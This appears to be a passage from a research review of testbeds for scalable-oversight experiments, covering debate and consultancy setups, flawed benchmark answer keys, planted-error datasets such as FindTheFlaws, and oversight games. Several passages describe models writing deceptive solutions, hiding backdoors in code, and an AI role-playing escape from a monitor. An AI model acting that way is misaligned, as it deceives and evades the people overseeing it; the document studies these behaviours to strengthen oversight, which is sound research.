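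The reviewers had little chance to catch these errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article also reports an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. Scale AI, which created the set with the Center for AI Safety, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule for counting expert disagreement.

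Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists assessed each question, its answer and the writer's explanation, several models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 using repairs proposed by two independent teams of experts, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

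The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions had a serious fault:

| Model | Original set | Revised set | Questions with a changed text or answer, before revision | The same questions, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 26% of the set (7.8 divided by 29.9). The same calculation gives 26% for the other two models. The models mostly failed the changed questions before revision, so these questions account for about a third of each model's apparent mistakes. An own-answer experiment on the original set would therefore draw about a third of its apparent mistakes from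 questions that experts later decided to change.

Some of those mistakes were real, because the models still got about half of the changed questions wrong after revision. The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence and let models suggest repairs, so some revised keys may have moved towards what models tend to say. Experts made the final decisions, but the higher scores aren't independent proof that every revision was right.

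The new version has 1,811 confirmed or revised questions, which makes it much larger than Diamond, and its answer key is better than the original's. It still lacks GPQA's evidence about non-experts. Phan and colleagues required questions that a simple web search could not answer, but they describe no stage at which non-experts attempt them. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the judges' solo scores first.

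Some of the questions would also make poor debates. Phan and colleagues accepted questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs. If two debaters disagree about a date, the judge has nothing to reason about unless one of them can quote a reliable source. Most of the questions aren't multiple choice, so researchers would need to supply a convincing wrong answer, and the models' failed attempts would be a good place to find one.

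### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which form Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original 350. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the flawed problems and removed the other 12.

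Models helped to find these errors. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any new scores came out. This was a sensible way to repair a benchmark, but it makes the answer key less independent of the models. Few reviewers will re-solve a problem that takes a specialist two days, so as questions get harder, their authors depend more on models to check the key.

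Top models also get too few FrontierMath problems wrong. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

Even with an older model, FrontierMath would be hard to use with human judges. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 remaining problems, so outside researchers can't show judges the rest. The account of the set includes no test of non-experts, though they would almost certainly fail. More seriously, most lay judges would not understand the problem, let alone an objection to one step of its solution. An economist who can see why two measurements matter in the enzyme question would have much more trouble deciding whether a debater had misapplied a theorem in algebraic geometry.

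### How long a harder set lasts

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on a podcast that GPQA lasted about two years before models saturated it. He considers this a good result for a set that predates today's reasoning models, and attributes it partly to the money and expert time spent on the questions. The interviewer said that most benchmarks now last only months, and that developers are spending millions of dollars on some of the harder ones. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

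The useful period for an oversight experiment is shorter than this. A model that solves 5% of the problems can give a judge little help, and GPT-4's debates on GPQA failed partly because the debaters lacked the knowledge. By the time a model can help, the set may be close to saturation. Recruiting judges and collecting thousands of verdicts could take up much of the time left before saturation.

Burnham doesn't regard saturation as a failure, since people can still learn from a saturated benchmark what models can do, though this is little help in an own-answer experiment. Epoch AI has also started testing models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, 17 of which have been solved since the set's release. Unsolved problems have no answer key that could be wrong, but until someone solves a problem, an experimenter has no recorded answer against which to check a judge's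 verdict.

Harder questions can draw more mistakes from leading models for a year or so, but they are considerably more expensive and their answer keys are less reliable. Changing the task avoids having to wait for a leading model to make mistakes.

### What the location of an error adds

Consider a solution to the enzyme question that ends in the wrong answer:

1. The drug halves the top speed of the reaction.
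2. Extra substrate can't restore the old top speed, so the drug is not competing for the substrate's place.
3. The drug must therefore bind the enzyme whether that place is full or empty.
4. The answer is C.

The first error is in step 3, which ignores the possibility that the drug binds only when the substrate's binding site is already occupied. An economist might instead reject the solution at step 2 because she wrongly believes that enough substrate would always displace the drug. She would be right that the solution is flawed, but asking her to name the first wrong step would reveal her misunderstanding.

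Because of her misunderstanding, she would also reject a sound solution that contained step 2. Developers who trained a model on her objections would teach it to avoid a correct statement.

Older models, at least, often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 argue about whether 648 computer programs worked. Programmers examined the arguments that reached the right conclusion and found problems in 323 of them. Scoring only the conclusions would have rated all 648 as equally good.

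Asking judges to locate the error also makes guessing less useful. A judge who rejects every solution will be right about all the flawed ones, but if she picks a step at random from a flawed eight-step solution, she will find the recorded error only one time in eight.

### The five datasets in FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* because most oversight experiments had recorded only whether a judge accepted or rejected a solution. Its datasets include both planted errors and errors that models made while answering or arguing.

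| Dataset | Subject | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance | GPT-4 altered 95 expert solutions |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical licensing exams | GPT-4 answered 319 questions, most of them wrongly |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 452 arguments for right and wrong answers |
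| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, physics and chemistry | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, which specialists revised |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 put bugs into half of 648 programs |

Planting good errors took a lot of checking. Recchia and colleagues kept only 95 of the 187 TheoremQA questions that had expert solutions. They dropped the others because the original data contained mistakes, the explanation was too brief to verify, or GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the altered solution still reached the right answer by coincidence.

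Python650 includes an altered program only if it failed test cases and GPT-4 did not notice the bug when asked to check the program. Two programmers then reviewed every program. A computer science lecturer settled the 32 cases in which they disagreed with each other or with the recorded verdict.

The errors in Adversarial MedQA and CELS are closer to those a supervisor would see in practice. Adversarial MedQA contains GPT-4's answers, with clinicians' comments on what was wrong, but its selection process left many of the answer keys in doubt. In CELS, at least two specialists read every sentence of every argument and marked anything illogical, untrue or misleading. Its evaluation omits sentences the specialists disagreed on.

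### Deceptive solutions to GPQA questions

GPQA Diamond Plus covers the 191 Diamond questions that remained after Recchia and colleagues set aside seven with disputed answers. Each question comes with a correct solution in numbered steps and a flawed one that argues for a wrong answer. The first error in each flawed solution is marked.

GPT-4 drafted both the correct and the flawed solutions. Specialists then revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 correct solutions and changed 165 of the 198 flawed ones, the latter counted before the seven questions were set aside. Under the instructions, the errors had to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the web, and each flawed solution had to contain one clear first error that other specialists would recognise.

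Planted errors make up for the shortage of mistakes on Diamond. A researcher can show judges 191 flawed solutions, enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors they catch. Researchers can also choose how often errors appear. They could show a judge 19 correct solutions for every flawed one, to see whether she stays alert when the model is nearly always right.

The deceptive solutions could also help with debate. Models told to defend a wrong answer have often conceded, so a researcher could give the dishonest side a specialist's solution as its opening statement. The debater might still concede later, but the judge would at least have seen a serious argument for the wrong answer.

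Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options for 19 questions, mostly because a specialist could not write a convincing argument for any of the original wrong answers. GPQA's non-experts never saw these versions. The instructions asked for solutions that would fool non-experts, but the published evaluation tested the solutions on models. Before using the set with human judges, an experimenter should measure how often people accept the flawed solutions without help, because an oversight method can add little if judges already catch most of the errors.

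### How models and experts scored

Recchia and colleagues later extended their tests to eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models first had to decide whether a solution was correct, then identify the error, or the first error for TheoremQA and GPQA. The next table gives results for identifying errors. Meta Python650 uses arguments about whether a program works, and Alt Meta Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason.

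| Dataset | Best model | Comparison score | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| CELS Law | 81.9% | 58.7% | One lawyer |
| CELS Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority of three clinicians |
| CELS Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One Lojban expert |
| Meta Python650 | 76.8% | 59.6% | Programmers |
| Alt Meta Python650 | 40.1% | 26.4% | Programmers |
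| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% | o3, shown both solutions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% | o3, shown both solutions |

No human expert has a clear lead over the best model. The three clinicians led on surgery by less than three points, but they assessed only 39 flawed sentences, too few for a lead that small to be meaningful. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the Lojban expert was well ahead of every model. OpenAI's o3, released the following month, closed the gap. Changing the task did not prevent saturation for long, even on the hardest dataset.

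Competent experts could still have scored low, because a person got credit only for identifying the same problem as another expert, and two clinicians may each find a real but different fault in the same answer. A Claude model decided whether the descriptions matched, which could also have favoured certain ways of describing an error.

The comparison score for GPQA Diamond Plus comes from o3, though it is easy to mistake for a human score. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. It agreed with the specialists' record 78.5% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be o3's mistakes, but in others the recorded location may be debatable. An experimenter could ask a second specialist to mark the first error independently, and leave out the solutions on which the two specialists disagree. Without this check,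 errors in the recorded locations would replace errors in the answer key.

Verdicts alone can also be misleading. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The newest of these models dates from May 2025, so today's leading models would probably do better on both tasks. That improvement matters less for oversight experiments, because a strong model can act as the critic for a weaker judge, such as Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model on several of the tasks.

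Some earlier evidence suggests that critics can help. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and others in which people who saw a model's critique found about 50% more flaws in summaries. This result may not carry over to GPQA, because a lay reader can check a summary much more easily than a chemistry solution. The deceptive solutions could be used to test whether it does.

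### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A judge who learns to catch planted errors may learn to catch only the kinds of errors that people plant. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from those that a deceptive model, or a model trained through debate, would make.

Their own data give some reason for concern. A GPQA Diamond Plus solution has one recorded first error, which specialists tried to make unambiguous. The arguments in CELS, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote without instructions to put an error in a particular place, are much messier:

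| CELS subject | Sentences | Flawed | Specialists divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 39% | 17% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 36% | 23% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 25% | 20% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 57% | 16% |

An average surgery argument had nearly three flawed sentences, and an average Lojban argument nearly six. On roughly one sentence in five or six, specialists could not agree whether anything was wrong. A judge reading such an argument can find a real error almost anywhere, but may struggle to decide which one matters. In a solution with a planted error, she has to find a single bad step among good ones.

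This comparison probably exaggerates the difference for today's models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were weak in these subjects, and they were told to defend the wrong answer in half of their arguments. A leading model that makes one mistake in a hundred steps may produce a solution much more like one with a planted error. But it may also leave out a relevant fact instead of stating a false one, which makes the error harder to locate. On the enzyme question, a model could overlook the second measurement and say nothing false until its conclusion.

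The difference could also make planted errors harder to spot than real ones. Specialists revised most of GPT-4's deceptive drafts to make the errors subtler where possible, while a model's honest mistakes aren't designed to escape notice. However, judges in Google DeepMind's debate experiments were more easily misled by wrong answers a model had chosen itself than by assigned ones, though that result concerns whole answers, not individual steps.

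Other collections contain models' own errors instead of planted ones. PRM800K, a 2023 dataset that Recchia and colleagues describe, has 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judgments show where the errors are, but the errors come from older models and from a subject in which each step usually follows clearly from the last.

The audit of Humanity's Last Exam also produced a collection of specialists' own mistakes. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 66% of the explanations in mathematics invalid, 66% in biology and medicine, and 70% in chemistry. They sorted the faults into ten types, such as circular reasoning and missing assumptions, and published corrections. Researchers could give judges the original explanations and ask them to find the faults. They would first have to remove many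 of the explanations, because 40% of the recorded faults in chemistry and 63% in computer science concerned notation or format. Zhai and colleagues tested models on answering the questions but not on finding these faults, so it isn't known how hard the faults are to find.

The best check would be to give the same judges both planted errors and a model's genuine errors on questions from the same field. If a method helped equally with both, researchers could have more confidence in results from the larger set of planted errors. *FindTheFlaws* doesn't allow this comparison because its planted and genuine errors come from different subjects.

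### Judges who already know the answer

Every flawed solution in GPQA Diamond Plus reaches a wrong answer, so a model judge that can answer the question correctly can reject the solution from its last line alone. The top model in Vals AI's table could get about 95% of its verdicts right this way. The set is therefore saturated as a test of such a judge's verdicts, just as the original questions are.

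The judge can't find the first error by looking only at the last line. Telling it that an error exists and giving it the right answer helps, but the advantage seems limited. Even when given the correct solution, o3 matched the recorded error only 78.5% of the time, about nine points more than the best model without that help. Some of the mismatches occur because the error's location is debatable, so a stronger judge may have less room for improvement than these figures suggest.

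Researchers could remove the advantage by including solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step. Suppose a solution to the enzyme question relies on the rule that any drug that lowers the top speed must bind only enzyme already holding its substrate, and concludes that the answer is B. The conclusion is right, but the rule is false, since a drug that binds the enzyme with or without its substrate also lowers the top speed. A judge should reject this solution after checking the reasoning, but will accept it if they only compare B with the answer key.

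Alt Meta Python650 tests this ability and produced the lowest scores in *FindTheFlaws*. The best model identified the recorded fault in 40.1% of the arguments, while the programmers identified it in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues found that models and people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right. They warn that the low agreement among programmers may mean some of the faults are ambiguous. A similar set for GPQA would need several specialists to agree on each error before a judge saw it.

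Human non-experts can't skip the solution so easily if researchers control their access to the web and chatbots. Newer model judges may also have been trained on the flawed solutions and recorded errors in the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, which are public. Before using a model as a judge, researchers should ask specialists to write a few new flawed solutions, then check that the model finds those errors about as often as the published ones.

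## Tasks that can be checked without an expert

Humanity's Last Exam and *FindTheFlaws* both relied on specialists, whose time is expensive and whose mistakes end up in the answer key. Some tasks don't need a specialist to mark them. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct output, the rules of a game determine who won, and a published record or a later proof can settle whether a claim was true.

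### Debates about programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest tasks whose answers a computer can check. They chose 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

In this own-answer experiment, a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of it acts as the critic. After the critic agrees or disagrees, each writes two speeches. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's current speech. A weaker model from the same family reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct, but it can't run code. The experiment compares this setup with open consultancy.

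The first two columns of figures below show how often each model solves the tasks alone. The other columns show the accuracy of verdicts on the proposer's solutions, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Debater alone | Judge alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Always following the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
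| ARC-AGI-2: Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2: Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| Programming: gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Programming: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

The paper's own measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because she never identifies a wrong one.

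Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pairing and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Claude. With simpler instructions for the judge, the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The other two pairings changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points. Neither change was significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

Every judge also beat the deference baseline, even after consultancy, unlike the people in Recchia and colleagues' sandwiching experiments. The baseline was easier to beat here because the proposers were right only 60% to 74% of the time. After debate, Gemini 3 Flash accepted all 75 correct grids and rejected 35 of the 45 wrong ones.

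### Whether the judge adds anything

Elasky and colleagues conclude that even when a critic assesses solutions better than the judge, the judge must still check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In one programming problem, the proposer's code had to build a branching network with a required total, or report that none existed. The code used too low a minimum for the total. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a three-node case with an impossible total and found that the code produced a network with the wrong total.

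When the critic raised a similar objection, that the code failed on an input of zero, the gpt-oss judge replied that the code treated zero as a special case, although the code contains no such line. A Claude model that reviewed the transcripts found that this judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% of those after debate. The researchers had not yet compared these ratings with a human reviewer's.

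A more basic problem is that, in all five pairings, always following the critic would have been about as accurate as the judge was after debate (last column of the table). *When does debate help a weak judge* itself says that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

Oversight needs a judge because the critic may be wrong or deceptive. It is sensible for the judge to follow a good critic, but if developers could count on the critic's honesty, they could use its verdict directly. Here the critic had good reason to be accurate, because its instructions said it would lose if it disagreed with a correct solution. One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier adversarial debates, said the method sounded like a "scaffolded grader". Researchers could test the judge by secretly telling some critics to mislead it, then checking whether it still does better than someone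 who always follows the critic.

Results with a stronger judge support the same interpretation. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the programming debates, macro-F1 after debate hardly changed (from 0.833 to 0.837), but macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The critic's ability seems to limit how well the judge can do after a debate, and a stronger judge comes close to that limit without one.

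In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the speeches after the critic's first statement in 94% to 99% of cases. Experiments with human judges could therefore be much cheaper, because the judges would have to read only a solution and one critique. The later speeches may still matter when a critic is trying to deceive, since the proposer would then need a chance to reply.

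In June 2026, the researchers added three sets of mathematics problems to the post. Debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairings, partly because the proposer's defence made judges worse. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Experiments comparing debate with consultancy should therefore also show some judges only the solution.

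### Tests that reject correct programs

Running a program against tests gives a clear verdict, but that verdict can be wrong if a test is faulty. One task in BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test expected nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted their solutions, so the test marked all three wrong.

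Elasky and Nakasako, who also led the later study, reported in February 2026 that 171 of the set's 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions. Repairing the set raised the accuracy of judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points. A later review flagged problems in 646 tasks, or 57%. Language models did most of that review, so the figure is not a firm error rate, but the review found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly.

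Faulty tests can distort the comparison between methods as well as the scores. In debate, a critic who notices that a test is wrong can truthfully say that a good program will fail it. Debate is then scored as succeeding if the judge sides with the critic, and as failing if the judge agrees with the proposer that the program does what the description asks. A consultant has no opponent to point out the faulty test. Such tests may therefore affect debate more than consultancy, in which case the simple correction for errors in GPQA's key would not work here.

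The February experiments show how hard it can be to tell a bad method from a bad test. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In the worst case, when two GPT-5 proposers had both written faulty programs, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to a judge assuming that one of two confident debaters must be right. The May paper instead attributes it to faulty tests and descriptions. But according to the February post, these experiments used the repaired set, so the faults in the original set can't be the whole explanation.

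CodeContests+ also has tests written by a language model, and Elasky and colleagues report no comparable review of them. As a testbed, it still has advantages over GPQA. It is nearly five times as large as Diamond, and the larger Qwen proposer got about 257 problems wrong, enough to measure how often judges catch mistakes. Researchers can also add tests without hiring a scientist, and a programmer can usually settle a dispute by running the code.

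This last advantage also makes the experiment somewhat artificial. A real supervisor would run the code before reading any debate, but the judge wasn't able to. Some of the judge's ignorance therefore came from the rules of the experiment, as it did in the QuALITY debates, where the judge couldn't read the story.

### How quickly ARC-AGI-2 aged

ARC-AGI-2 has a more reliable answer key, because the program only has to compare two grids. It also provided the needed gap between models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, a much wider gap than in any of the programming pairings.

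The study came out in May 2026. In July, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, verified a score of 92.5%, and OpenAI has since reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize keeps separate puzzles for its official tests, so these scores may not be for exactly the same set the study used. On 120 puzzles, they would mean nine and six wrong answers. The top model in Vals AI's table also gets nine questions wrong on Diamond.

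If a judge caught mistakes in GPT-6 Astra's answers as often as Gemini 3 Flash did, it would reject about three of the six wrong grids after consultancy and five after debate. Chance could easily produce this difference, even though the effect would be as large as the one in the study.

In Elasky and Nakasako's February experiments with an earlier set of ARC puzzles, both GPT-5 proposers solved the puzzle in only 44% of rounds, and this was the only set on which debate won. By June, the researchers listed it too among the sets their models had saturated.

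Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so as a judge it would still be much weaker than a debater that solves 95%. This gap keeps debates possible when the debaters are assigned answers to defend. But a weaker judge doesn't make the proposer wrong more often, so experiments in which the proposer defends its own answer still have too few mistakes to study, as on GPQA.

One solution is to use different models as proposer and critic, with an older model supplying the answers and a leading model criticising them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45 wrong grids would remain available, because Elasky and colleagues include saved outputs in their public code release. The experiment would show whether a weak judge can use advice from a critic far more capable than itself, but it would provide little evidence about catching a leading model's own mistakes.

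Researchers could use those wrong grids as the answers to defend in assigned-answer debates. They are real mistakes, and some were convincing enough to get past both the critic and the judge. The judges would still have to be models, because ARC's designers chose puzzles that people can solve, and a human judge could often work out the answer and ignore the debate.

### Games with measured skill gaps

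Games in which one player is told to deceive the other avoid the shortage of wrong answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four such games to study how much weaker a supervisor can be than the model it supervises.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by talking and voting. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a working program and a supervisor looks for it. In the role-play Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The fourth game is debate, with the judge as the supervisor.

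The researchers rated players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If a supervisor's rating is D points below its opponent's, its expected chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Each model received one rating as a supervisor and another as an opponent. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response.

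They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model has nothing more to learn. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. Two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. Once models found the best strategy, further gains in general ability didn't improve their play. A game can therefore saturate too, although the other four games are far more complicated.

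One encouraging result for debate was that, on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage over them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor, but mainly because more of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked at all. The working ones were no harder to detect, and the researchers add that many would be obvious to a person.

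Engels and colleagues also estimated how well supervision would work in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed. For a final model 400 points above the first supervisor, they estimated success rates of 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in debate. These rates are not directly comparable, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four, but it is close to the rate expected with no supervision at all.

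Mafia and Backdoor Code have a clear record of the truth. In Mafia, the researchers know who the killer was, and in Backdoor Code, they can run the altered program on the input that triggers the fault. Wargames has no such record, because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, determines whether the AI system escaped. The debates used existing question sets, so any errors in the answer keys remain.

Games also let researchers run as many trials as they can afford and replace the models on both sides as better ones appear. But games lack GPQA's gap in expertise. The rules of Mafia hide the killer's identity from villagers, even those who understand the game perfectly. Experiments with Mafia may therefore show whether a supervisor can spot a liar, but they don't show whether an economist can follow a biochemist's objection.

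Measured ratings would be useful in other experiments, though. Researchers usually pick a weaker judge from whatever models are available. If they rated debaters and judges on the same scale, they could keep the gap between the two constant as the debaters improve, or widen it gradually to see where a method stops working.

### Disputed claims and judges with opinions

Human judges are hard to include in experiments on programs. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from models arguing for one answer or both. The project was dropped after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. The experiment needed convincing arguments for wrong answers as well as a reliable answer key.

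People often have opinions on factual claims about public health, and some are wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The answer key came from an earlier dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific papers. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

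Each judge first marked a claim true or false. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant with a randomly assigned answer, and judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
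| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a significant difference. Among sceptics, the advantage was only 4.7 points. This smaller difference could be due to chance, since the text gives a p-value of 0.2, although a figure caption describes it as significant.

Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe the consultant, a familiar problem. They finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. The study doesn't compare debate with open consultancy. The rise in judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debate sessions is more informative, though some judges might have improved just by thinking about the claim for another ten minutes.

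Unlike GPQA, the study includes judges who already hold an opinion about the answer. An economist who reads the enzyme question has no stake in it, but many real supervisors will start with a firm opinion. When judges with mainstream views started out right and a consultant defended the wrong answer, they kept their correct view only 39.5% of the time. Across all sessions, judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

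The two groups' beliefs may not have mattered much to the task. Sceptics began only two to four points below the others, so most of the claims probably didn't depend on the issues that divided the groups. A better test would use claims on which the two groups start far apart.

The claims meet most of the conditions for an assigned-answer experiment. The answer key comes from a record independent of the debaters, the false versions are plausible enough to mislead more than a third of judges, and the supply of wrong answers won't shrink as models improve. The knowledge gap between debaters and judges is weaker, because judges did better than guessing before they heard from the debaters. The debaters also had reference documents, so part of their help to judges may have been finding the right source.

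Model judges are a poor replacement for people here. GPT-4o judges told to adopt participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, but even when playing sceptics they still had whatever they had learned about COVID-19 in training.

### Problems that nobody has solved yet

Researchers can avoid leaked answers altogether by using problems whose answers don't exist yet, such as the unsolved ones in Epoch AI's Erdős set.

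Some solutions to such problems are very easy to check. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Nearly 200 years later, two mathematicians found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Finding the numbers was hard, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that they refute the conjecture. Longer proofs usually need an expert reader, unless someone translates them into a formal language in which a computer can verify each step. Even then, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

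In an oversight experiment, critics and judges could record verdicts on a model's claimed solution to an open problem before anyone knows whether it is right. Researchers would score the verdicts once a proof or counterexample was available. No participant could have memorised the answer, and there would be many mistakes to catch because models still fail on most open problems.

A later proof shows whether a conjecture is true, but not whether a judge was right about a different argument for the same conclusion. If that argument contained a gap, the judge was right to reject it even though the conclusion was correct. To score the verdict, somebody still has to examine the original argument, or a computer has to check a formal version of it.

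The 17 Erdős problems solved so far are also far too few. An experimenter who needs 170 wrong solutions could collect ten failed attempts at each problem, but attempts at the same problem often repeat the same mistake. The solved problems are probably easier than those that remain, so a method that works on them might fail on the rest. As with FrontierMath, lay judges wouldn't understand most of the arguments, so the judges would probably be weaker models.

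These problems would make a good final test for a method that has already worked on larger sets, partly because researchers can't adjust the method to fit an answer key they don't have yet.

### From checkable work to work nobody can check

Elasky and colleagues want to apply debate to research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning. They have not yet built testbeds from such work, and they call debate's success there a hypothesis. A judge can settle a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by tracing a few lines of code, but she may have to run a study to settle an objection about a hidden assumption in the proposal.

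Their own results suggest that critics become less reliable as their claims become harder to check. Critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on ARC-AGI-2, and in 3.0% to 10.7% on the programming problems. The researchers think this is because a false account of what a program does can sound plausible, whereas a false rule about a grid soon conflicts with the examples. The two tasks also used different models, which could explain the gap instead. If the researchers are right, false objections should be even more common in debates about experimental design.

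Checking only the final answer can also miss poor reasoning. In a pilot debate about a mathematical inequality, the proposer reached the right number but left the most important step unproved, and the critic accepted it. A program that compares numbers would count this as a success. In open-ended research there may be no final number to compare, so the judge would have only the reasoning to assess. The researchers suggest grading it against detailed criteria, but experts would have to write and apply them.

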